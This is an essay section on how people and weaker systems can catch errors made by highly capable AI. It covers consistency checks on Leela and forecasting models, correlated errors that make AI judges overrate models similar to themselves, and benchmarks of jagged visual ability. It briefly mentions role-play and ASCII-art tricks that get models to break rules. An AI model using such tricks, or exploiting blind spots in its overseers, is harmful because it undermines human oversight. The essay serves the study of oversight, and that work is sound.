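In a class of cases where the system errs half the time, the same calculation gives 0.95. The judge needs to know which class a case belongs to, as a chess player does when recognising a fortress. Even a system with an excellent record can have a class like this. If the system is right 99.9% of the time overall and the class makes up 0.1% of all cases, the class accounts for half of the system's errors.

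Disagreements are useful even to someone who knows of no such class. In 100,000 cases, the system makes 100 errors, and the person disagrees with 95 of them and with 4,995 correct answers. Anyone with a reliable way to settle these 5,090 disagreements could catch 95% of the system's errors by examining about 5% of the cases.

This depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the person made the same mistake in 80 of the 100 cases where the system is wrong, only 20 of the system's errors would show up as disagreements. A weaker judge is most useful when its errors differ from the system's and there is a way to find out which is right.

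### Answers that cannot all be true

A consistency check needs no second opinion, because it compares the system's answers with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* gives the general rule as

P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(y₁, y₂, …).

The x's are questions and the y's are their true answers. P is a relation between the questions, and people can verify that it holds. When it does, the relation Q must hold between the true answers. If the system's answers violate Q, at least one of them is false, and people can prove this without knowing any of the true answers.

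In one of the paper's examples, written three years before the tournament, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. A team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so its chance of surviving must be at least as high as its chance of winning. If the model gives Argentina only a 40% chance of surviving, the two forecasts can't both be right. The check doesn't show whether the 50% is too high, the 40% is too low, or both are wrong.

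Squared errors help show why the model's forecasts can be called wrong before anyone has played. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table compares the errors of the model's forecasts with those of a consistent pair, 45% for both.

| Argentina's result | Total squared error, 50% and 40% | Total squared error, 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Wins the tournament | 0.61 | 0.605 |
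| Survives the group stage but doesn't win | 0.61 | 0.505 |
| Goes out in the group stage | 0.41 | 0.405 |

The consistent pair does better whatever happens, so someone who knows nothing about football can improve on the model's forecasts. However, 45% may still be a bad forecast for both events.

### Consistency checks on chess engines

The researchers tested Leela with 400 simulations per position, which they consider enough for superhuman play. Leela's scores run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw. Four checks compared scores that ought to be equal, after allowing for which player is to move:

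- **Recommended move:** the score should stay about the same after Leela's own preferred move.
- **Forced move:** the score should stay the same after the only legal move.
- **Mirroring:** the score should stay the same if White and Black swap positions.
- **Board transformation:** without pawns or castling, the score should stay the same if someone rotates or reflects the board.

The first three checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. The last used 200,000 random positions in which both sides had the same four pieces. The table gives the share of positions where the scores differed by more than each amount.

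| Check | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Large failures are rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180. Board transformations probably produced the most failures partly because random positions look unlike the games Leela learned from, and partly because the researchers tried seven transformations of each position and counted the largest difference.

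In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Comparing the two scores here revealed a blunder that people could identify. More often, such a comparison proves only that one of the two scores is wrong, which is still much more specific than the proof from self-play.

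A wrong score doesn't always lead to a bad move. If Leela overrates every move in a position by the same amount, it will still choose the best one.

People can use these failures to correct the engine. If Leela gives scores a and b to two equivalent positions, the squared error of the average score is (a − b)²/4 less than the average of the two squared errors, a reduction of 0.0625 when the scores differ by 0.5. So a person who knows only the rules of chess can make Leela's scores more accurate, and Leela is not efficient relative to that person if efficiency means leaving no room for such a correction. But scoring both positions takes twice as much computation, and Leela might gain more by using it to search further.

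More search makes Leela more consistent. Using eight times as many simulations reduced its failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the check and the size of the difference. The researchers found that failures fell roughly as a power of the amount of search. If that trend continued, removing 99% of the failures would take about 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

The researchers also used a genetic algorithm to look for failures. It started with random positions, kept those where Leela's score changed most when the board was turned upside down, and then combined and altered them to make new ones. Against Leela with 1,600 simulations, it found up to nine times as many large failures as a random search, though the random search found more small ones.

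As with the rings in Go, the researchers needed a machine to find many of the errors efficiently. But the genetic algorithm can't play chess, and a person can check that two boards are equivalent, so people can see these errors without a stronger system. The researchers also found failures of all four kinds in Stockfish, although most of its scores differed by no more than 0.25.

### Consistency checks on forecasts

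Forecasting is a natural use for these checks because nobody knows the right answers yet. In the same 2023 paper, the researchers asked two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4, for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it wouldn't. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 52.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5 and 10.9% for GPT-4. The difference between the models was much smaller on a more complicated rule about conditional probabilities, with serious violations in 68.6% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 58.8% for GPT-4.

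Training or prompting a model to pass one check may not help with others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its serious failures on opposite questions fell to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues extended the method to ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They counted a model's forecasts as a failure if they were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, failed on more than half of the pairs of opposite events.

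They also compared consistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. On questions from forecasting websites, one check on conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score across models, so the more consistent models were usually more accurate. Other checks had much weaker correlations, and on a second set of questions some correlations were negative. The link may exist simply because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

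A model can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, but this did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other consistency checks. A forecaster who knows nothing about the questions can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every one.

Recent models still give contradictory answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how likely a share's next-day return was to fall in various ranges. One model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined. If these probabilities were betting prices, someone could buy bets on the separate ranges, sell a bet on the combined range and profit whatever the share price did, which is called a Dutch book. The average guaranteed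 profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for the most consistent model to 0.199 for the least.

The models answered the questions in separate sessions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to the most consistent model at once, its contradictions almost disappeared. A tester should therefore be cautious about answers that a system gives together, because the system can make them consistent without making them true. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, and whose forecasts are perfectly consistent.

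In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to remove contradictions among the forecasts of a system that used GPT-5.1 and searched the news. Adjusting the forecasts to a consistent set of probabilities removed every contradiction they measured, but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Having a language model with no special training reconcile the forecasts also removed them all, but made the Brier score 4.0% worse.

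The most accurate method was to train a relatively small language model to read the forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the forecaster's answers. This reduced the contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Contradictions are good evidence of an error, but a judge usually needs other information to identify it.

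### Waiting for the outcome

Manheim imagines an AI that detects cancer on a scan where no doctor can see it. By the doctors' judgment, the AI has made a mistake. If the patient develops a visible tumour a year later, the AI was right, but people will learn this only if someone compares the scan with the later diagnosis. If the AI instead reports hidden cancers in a thousand people and almost none of them ever develops a tumour, the same follow-up can show doctors that it was wrong, even if they are no better at reading the scans.

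A single outcome rarely proves that a forecast was wrong, because unlikely things happen. Suppose a system gives a 90% chance to each of many independent events, and only 80% of them occur. If the forecasts were right, the standard error of the observed share after n events would be √(0.9 × 0.1/n) = 0.3/√n. The gap of 10 percentage points is twice the standard error after 36 events. If 89% of the events occur, the gap is 1 point, and it takes 3,600 events for that to be twice the standard error. People can find large errors this way fairly quickly, but they need many similar cases to find small ones.

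Judges never get to see some outcomes. Manheim worries that doctors will reject an AI's treatment because it looks dangerous to them, and so never find out that it would have worked. If doctors instead accept a poor recommendation and no patient receives the better treatment, they may have no evidence that the AI was wrong. Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, the fact that the disaster didn't happen doesn't show that the warning was mistaken.

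### Checking a proof

Manheim expects that we will probably notice when AI becomes superhuman at mathematics, because people can check a proof that they could not have found. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check them. If a long proof is written in a formal language, a simple program can check that every step follows from the rules.

A mistake in a proof shows that the argument fails, but the conclusion may still be true. A correct proof can also prove the wrong statement. An engineer who asks whether a bridge is safe may receive a valid proof that it can carry its traffic, and nobody may notice that the proof assumes there is no wind. Most practical advice doesn't come with a proof. A person can check a claimed checkmate move by move, but checking that a quiet middlegame move was the best available is much harder.

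### Asking another AI

A second AI can read far more of a system's work than people can. If the second AI is no stronger than the system it judges, an error that people find with its help still counts as one that humans can see. But two AIs may make the same mistakes, and how often they agree is a poor measure of how often that happens.

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. They will therefore match on 82% by chance. Error consistency measures how far the actual figure exceeds this:

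(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Suppose the two models are both right or both wrong on 90% of the questions. The error consistency is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Both models are wrong on five of every 100 questions, when we would expect only one by chance.

Error consistency counts two models as matching even if they give different wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called CAPA that corrects this. It uses the same formula, but the observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own stated probabilities. CAPA calculates the agreement expected by chance by assuming that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. With four options and two models that are right 90% of the time, the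 expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, nine models judged whether other models' answers were right, without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger model from another family as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model had scored 41% and the larger one 51%.

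*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend in three collections of 349, 71 and 20 models. The 71 models answered four-option questions, and when two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. When one model's answers were used to grade the others, it overrated weaker models because it accepted the errors they shared. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

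Part of this agreement may come from the questions. A plausible wrong option can lead otherwise dissimilar models to make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by checking how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the questions are flawed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and good models answer all 20 correctly but are marked wrong. Those 20 questions would make up 5% of the recorded errors for a model that scores 60%, but 40% for a model that scores 95%. Some of the apparent rise in shared mistakes could therefore come from accurate models giving the same correct answers and being marked wrong.

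This probably doesn't explain all of it, and tests of newer models give little reason to think the problem has gone away. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of comparisons. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information as n judges with an average correlation of r is

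n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which gives about 1.4 for these three.

Adding weaker judges can help. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five smaller ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The smaller models made more errors, but often different ones. But greater independence didn't always lead to better decisions. A majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three frontier models alone. On a second set of comparisons, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed group did best.

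A majority vote can also hide a correct minority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but nobody could have identified it from the votes alone. When several models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

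Forecasting models share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. People may therefore be useful judges even when they forecast less accurately than the models, if they make mistakes on different questions.

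### Errors that escape every check

An error can escape all these checks if it fits with the system's other answers, other AIs and people make it too, and no proof or observable outcome exposes it. Suppose an AI recommends a treatment that works, but less well than another that nobody uses. Its answers about the treatment are consistent. Doctors and other AIs have learned from the same medical literature and approve of the recommendation. The patients improve, so their outcomes don't reveal the error.

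Nobody had tried the alternative treatment, but researchers could still expose this error by randomly assigning patients to one of the two treatments. They can't run that experiment for a decision that people can make only once, such as how to respond to a particular international crisis, so they may never learn that a different response would have been better.

It is hard to know how many errors of this kind a system makes. If two independent checks find 100 and 80 errors, with 40 in common, the second check found 40% of the errors that the first found. If it also found 40% of all errors, there are 80/0.4 = 200 in total, and both checks missed 60. But this estimate assumes that an error missed by one check is no harder for the other to find. Errors that people and AIs share violate that assumption, so the true number could be much higher.

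## Why a broadly capable system can fail at what people find easy

People catch an AI's errors most easily on tasks they do well themselves. Whether a very capable system still makes errors on those tasks depends on whether what is easy for people is also easy for it. Chess engines, which do only one thing, misjudge fortresses that a beginner can read. A general system that writes software and proves theorems may also fail at something a child can do, even though its broad ability makes that seem unlikely.

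### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to bring computers to an adult's level at checkers or intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people still do it slowly and with effort. A person takes several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers but can spot a cup on a cluttered table in no noticeable time, even though spotting the cup takes far more computation. People don't notice that computation, so they think the task is simple.

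This explains why human effort is a poor guide to what will be difficult for machines. It doesn't imply that machines must always see and move badly, and they have improved a great deal in the decades since *Mind Children* appeared. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) examines how well an OpenAI model perceives and acts in physical or simulated surroundings. It concludes that the model, with well-designed supporting software, comes close to the top score on many isolated tests. The remaining difficulties include long tasks, recovering from failures and carrying skills over from one task to another.

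### Intelligence without a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system's intelligence is more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments.

Ranking two systems on this definition requires choosing goals and environments, scoring both systems on each, and deciding how much each one counts. Suppose a system scores 9 out of 10 at mathematics and 4 at interpreting everyday scenes, while a person scores 6 at both. If the two abilities count equally, the system averages 6.5 and ranks above the person. If scenes count twice as much as mathematics, the system's average falls to about 5.7 and the person ranks higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no set of weights is uniquely correct, so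 any single scale of intelligence is arbitrary.

They call the typical human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence" and the pattern they expect from AI "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one domain. This happens because AI systems reach their answers differently from people. Several kinds of animal evolved flight separately, and their different wings work well in different conditions. Similarly, a network may label most photographs as people do but fail on some that people find obvious.

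Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem obvious. They add that such a failure doesn't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that a system can do the other things that people with high scores can do.

Predicting these failures depends on the claim about different methods, because even without a single scale, a system could in principle be ahead of people on every ability. If the system in the example scored 9 and 7 against the person's 6 and 6, it would be ahead with any weights, though nobody could say by exactly how much. The claim about different methods is harder to establish than the lack of a single scale, because different methods can both work almost perfectly.

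### Scattered and confident errors

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that many institutions have safeguards designed for human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. These safeguards work because people have a good idea of when and where other people go wrong. For example, someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing the answer.

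According to Schneier and Sanders, language models' errors don't cluster around topics in this way. A model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to make a mistake in calculus, and it sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

Scattered errors are harder to foresee. Suppose 10,000 answers contain 100 errors. If all the errors are in a group of 500 answers on one difficult topic, a reviewer who knows this can catch them all by checking those 500. If the errors are evenly scattered, checking 500 answers will catch about five. But people can easily recognise scattered errors that are as obvious as the one about cabbages.

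Schneier and Sanders give examples rather than measurements, and they describe the models of January 2025. The errors may also be less scattered than they look. Pleiss and colleagues later found that language models proposed illegal chess moves much more often in unfamiliar positions. A user who doesn't know what a model has seen in training may not notice this kind of clustering.

Some of the errors resemble human ones. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, as it changes people's answers in opinion polls. Pretending to be someone else can persuade both people and models to break rules. Other tricks, such as spelling out a dangerous request in large letters made from keyboard symbols, would never work on a person.

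Schneier and Sanders suggest, among other remedies, building models whose mistakes are more like ours. Those mistakes would be easier to predict, and existing safeguards would catch more of them. But a model that made only human mistakes would make them where its reviewers were likely to make them too.

### Why one rating predicts so much

The chance that a very capable system has no gaps depends on how strongly its abilities are correlated. Suppose it has a 99.9% chance of matching people on each of 5,000 abilities. If the abilities are independent, the chance that it matches people on all of them is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. If whatever makes it good at one ability makes it good at all of them, the chance could be close to 99.9%.

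Yudkowsky's 2025 dialogue *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* is about someone who underestimates how closely abilities correlate. Mr. Humman, a small-town club chess player, gives himself a 40% chance of beating a visiting International Master rated 2400. A young woman called Tessa replies that this would require a rating of 2330, which is correct under the Elo formula, since 1/(1 + 10^(70/400)) is about 0.40. Humman says that no single number can describe his play, because every strong player is better at some things and worse at others. After losing, he offers to team up with the master to make up for the master's weaknesses.

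Tessa accepts that players have different strengths. She imagines an arrow for every chess position, showing which of two players would probably choose the better move and by how much. When she compares Humman with the best player in town, she supposes that 90% of the arrows point to the best player. A rating works because most arrows point the same way in the positions that usually arise, so it doesn't require a single quantity called chess strength inside anyone's head.

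Humman later uses the same reasoning to dismiss superintelligence, arguing that intelligence doesn't fall on a single scale. Tessa answers that this argument would also prove he is no smarter than a squirrel.

That is a good reply to anyone who argues that, because intelligence has many dimensions, nothing could be much smarter than a person. It is less effective against Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. They can agree that some comparisons are lopsided and still expect exceptions.

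Some of the arrows in Tessa's picture favour Humman. If 10% do, he would probably choose the better move about four times in a 40-move game, but he wouldn't know which four. Tessa says that other International Masters might see the visitor's weaknesses, but this doesn't mean that Humman can. Each arrow also matters only as often as its position arises, so an opponent who can steer the game towards unusual positions can upset the ranking. For example, KataGo beats human amateurs, who beat its adversary, which beats KataGo.

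When the visiting master turns down Humman's offer, he also concedes that Humman must know many things he doesn't, but not about chess, which is a much smaller world than the Earth. One player can simply be better than another in that smaller world. For the argument to cover a general AI, the AI would have to be better at everything people do.

Tessa has reasons to think that a superintelligence could avoid failing at tasks people find easy. It could read all of the scientific literature in an hour, give itself new senses, share what it learned among a thousand copies and fix the flaws it saw in itself. Such a system would probably fail at few easy tasks. But it can fix only the flaws it notices, and it may lack the ability to notice some of them.

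### What counts as superhuman

Much of this dispute comes from different definitions of "superhuman". Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By this definition, a machine that counts worse than a person isn't ultraintelligent, whatever else it can do. Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence requires performance far better than humans' in "virtually all domains of interest". This permits a few exceptions, and people can argue that a failed task wasn't "of interest".

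Any definition of this type also depends on what counts as a single domain. A system can be far better than people at vision overall and still be unable to follow a tangled rope. That system is superhuman at vision if vision is one domain, but it is not superhuman in every domain if following ropes counts separately.

Even in a narrow domain where a system matches people on average, it can fail on individual questions that they get right. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 on tests of spatial reasoning about flat images, compared with 95.8 for people. If these scores are the percentages of questions answered correctly, and if Astra's errors are independent of people's, Astra would fail where a person succeeds on 0.04 × 0.958, or about 3.8%, of the questions. Almost all of its errors would therefore be on questions that a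 typical person gets right.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect systems with extraordinary abilities and some remaining gaps. They doubt that a system better than people at everything is the likely outcome, and they don't claim that such a system would fail at things people find easy. Tessa expects a superintelligence to find and close its gaps. They disagree about which systems will exist, so a stricter definition of "superhuman" would not settle the question.

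### Gaps between known answers

A gap is most surprising when it lies right beside something the system does well. The economist Joshua Gans models how this can happen. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, represents tasks as points on a line. The right answer wanders randomly along the line, so nearby tasks usually have similar answers. The system knows the answers at scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing a straight line between neighbouring known points. For a task x between known points a and b, its expected squared error is

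(x − a)(b − x)/(b − a).

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. A user who moves a short distance along the line can therefore go from an excellent answer to a poor one.

Gans compares the system to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on the short span and 80% on the long one, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. When known points are scattered randomly, a random task lies in a gap that is on average twice as long as the average gap. A test that gave every gap equal weight would therefore measure half of the error that users experience. Real tests may not have this problem, since a tester who samples questions the way users choose them would measure the average error users experience.

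Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans. Gans gives this as a reason surprising failures persist while average scores improve. But the failures do get smaller, because halving every gap also halves the average squared error.

The model doesn't explain why a system's gaps would contain tasks that people find easy, because it doesn't include what people know. We could add a person who knows different points. If the system knows the answers at 0 and 8 and the person knows the answer at 4, the system's expected squared error at 4 is 4 × 4/8 = 2, while the person makes no error and would recognise the system's mistake at once. This would never happen if the system also knew every point that the person knew.

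The system in the model makes the best possible use of what it knows, so Yudkowsky's argument about efficiency applies. People who know no more than the system can't predict the direction of its errors. But someone who knows where the gaps in its knowledge are can predict which answers are likely to be far off and avoid relying on them.

### Learning a task without learning its parts

People usually learn the simple parts of a skill first. An accountant can add, so people naturally assume that a machine that does accounts can add too. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) examines whether a similar assumption holds for small neural networks.

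In each round of the experiment, four weights arrive and each goes into one of five slots. The possible weights are 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9. Only the total in slot 1 matters. A total of 12 or less makes the board "low", 13 to 23 makes it "neutral", and 24 or more makes it "high". A hidden switch starts in the off position. A high board turns it on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it alone. The switch then sets the probabilities for the next board:

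| Switch | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| On | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Tsiokos trained networks with about 40,000 parameters, running each version three times from different starting points. The networks received the weights as input, with no explicit information about totals or the switch, and learned to predict the next board's category.

On ordinary sequences, the predictions were almost perfect, differing from the true probabilities by at most 0.0003 bits on average, compared with 0.0135 bits for a predictor that knew the current board but not the history. Yet all three networks failed on some specially constructed sequences, in which up to eight neutral boards followed a low or high one. In the worst cases, they assigned about 25 percentage points of probability to the wrong categories, which is the full difference between the two rows of the table and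 as large an error as if the switch were in the wrong position.

Tsiokos then trained a simple classifier to read the slot totals from the network's internal state. It could read the total for slot 1 on 97% to 98% of new boards. For the other four slots, training the network lowered the classifier's accuracy from between 24% and 37% to between 5% and 10%. Training had organised the network's internal state around the one total it needed. The classifier's accuracy measures what can be read from that state, which may differ from what the network uses.

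The totals were less reliable near the boundaries between categories. In a later round of the study, three networks misread 58, 328 and 87 of the 24,435 possible boards. Of those 473 misreadings, 433 were on boards whose slot 1 total was 11 to 13 or 23 to 25, although such boards make up 3.8% of all possible boards. A person can add 4, 4, 3 and 2 to get 13 and see that it is more than 12. Tsiokos didn't test people, but anyone who can add and knows the rules could recognise these errors and reasonably predict where to look for more.

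Other versions show that having the right totals may not be enough. Networks that also learned to output the totals, but made no direct use of that output in their predictions, misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. Feeding the output into the prediction reduced these figures to 117, 43 and 39. The format of the totals also mattered. The networks misread 0, 0 and 2 boards when given exact totals as a separate input for each possible value, but 317, 121 and 10 when given the same totals as ordinary numbers.

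A network could also lose a simple skill while learning a harder one. Tsiokos started with a network that got the total right for all 1,555 possible sequences of up to four weights in a slot. After one training step aimed only at improving the predictions, it got 393, 5 and 518 right in the three runs.

These networks are tiny and the game is artificial, so the experiment can't show that large language models fail for the same reason. Some failures remained unexplained even with perfect totals. But the results show that a network can become very good at a task without fully learning the simple quantity underlying it. Success at the harder task is therefore weaker evidence of the easier skill than it would be for a person.

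### A test of looking more than once

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) reports one of the largest recent gaps between people and AI. Its visual test uses tasks that require looking back at a picture repeatedly. One task is to trace a rope through a tangle and list the labels along it. Others are to count separate patches of grassland in an aerial view, or to find every piece of fabric with the same outline as a template.

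The test has 85 items, with five pictures for each of 17 kinds of task. A program generated the shapes and the correct answer for each item, and an image model turned the shapes into a realistic picture. Zhang and colleagues made the shapes and positions irregular so that no short description in words would contain the answer.

They tested six models at their highest reasoning settings. They also let three models write and run their own image-analysis code.

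| Participant | Correct, looking only | Correct, with own code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.2% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.7% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Three people, average | 96.1% | – |

The people took about half a minute per item. More reasoning helped the models very little. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting increased its score from 2.4% to 10.6% and made each item almost a hundred times as expensive. It also scored 2.4% when given the questions without the pictures.

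The errors followed patterns that a person could learn to expect. The models undercounted objects, and the shortfall grew as the pictures became more crowded. On three route-following tasks, they usually went wrong within the first one or two steps and never completed a route correctly. On two tasks that involved finding the differences between two pictures, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting missed every real difference.

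Writing code helped most when a model could reduce the task to cropping and measuring. It helped less with routes, and no model solved any item that involved counting tangled loops. In one maze, Claude's code mistook a shadowed hedge for an open path. Claude drew the resulting route over the picture, inspected it and accepted it, although Zhang and colleagues say that a glance at the drawing would have exposed the error. Claude had produced the evidence it needed to correct itself but couldn't use it, which shows why it is risky to assume that a capable system will find and repair its own flaws.

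The exact scores are uncertain because the test is small. GPT-5.5 answered 9 of 85 items correctly, so its true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 19%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that it scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks, but a model with the same 10.6% chance on every item would, on average, score zero on 17 × 0.894^5, or about 10, of the tasks by luck alone. The marking is also strict, since a count that is off by one earns nothing.

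None of this comes close to explaining a difference of 85 percentage points. The image model could have spoiled some answers by adding or removing objects, but people could not have scored 96.1% if it had done so often. The choice of tasks is a more serious limit, because the researchers picked ones they expected to be hard for models and manageable for people. The test therefore shows that a large gap exists but gives little indication of how often users would run into it.

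The visual test is also weak evidence about superhuman systems in the strict sense, because none of the models tested was superhuman at vision. KataGo's trouble with rings is better evidence that a system can fail at something simple within a task at which it is superhuman. The visual test does show that being very good at programming or mathematics doesn't guarantee an ability that almost every sighted person has.

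### Newer models on other visual tests

Zhang and colleagues' published results do not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so they may understate what the best current models can do. Other tests suggest that visual ability is improving quickly but unevenly. *SpaceAct* (2026) tests whether models can explore and act in three-dimensional scenes. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 84.1%, while seven of the ten models averaged 25.6%. None of the nine models that finished the test solved its hardest maze. These figures compare models with each other, so they don't show which tasks people would find easy.

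The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on a set of interactive puzzles, depending on the software and settings. The same model may therefore fail in one set-up and succeed in another.

Rasheed and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra with human scores on a wide range of visual tests:

| Visual ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
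|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems with images | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Reading text | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning, flat images | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning, three dimensions or several views | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Recognising what is in an image | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |

The human scores come from the separate tests and probably describe different groups of people, so small differences mean little. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of test. Claude Fable 5 scored 69.6 on counting here but solved only 3.5% of the items that Zhang and colleagues designed, many of which involve counting.

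The order of the table is still close to what Moravec described in 1988. Astra is well ahead of people on mathematical problems and well behind them at recognising and counting things. If its counting score is the percentage of correct answers, it gets about one count in six wrong, and a person could usually find the error by counting again.

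## Whether greater capability removes the visible mistakes

People who expect capable AI to stop making simple mistakes often reason that a capable system should have little trouble removing an error that is obvious to people. For example, a model that miscounts the objects in a picture may be able to notice that its counts are often wrong and fix the problem by practising on pictures with known answers, writing a program to do the counting, or asking a person.

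### What self-correction requires

A system can notice a failure only if the failure happens and the system can interpret the evidence. KataGo rarely encountered the rings it misjudged when it played against itself, so it had little chance to learn from them. In Zhang and colleagues' maze, Claude looked at a drawing of its own wrong route and accepted the route as correct.

Participants in an online exchange about AI risk debated whether a dangerous AI could miss a bias as simple as overconfidence. One thought it would notice after a few bad experiences, because general overconfidence shows up in many kinds of experiment. The AI could then correct the bias very easily by lowering all its confidence levels. The same participant argued that research requires many decisions about what to try next, so an AI that kept pursuing hopeless approaches would struggle to become dangerous in the first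 place.

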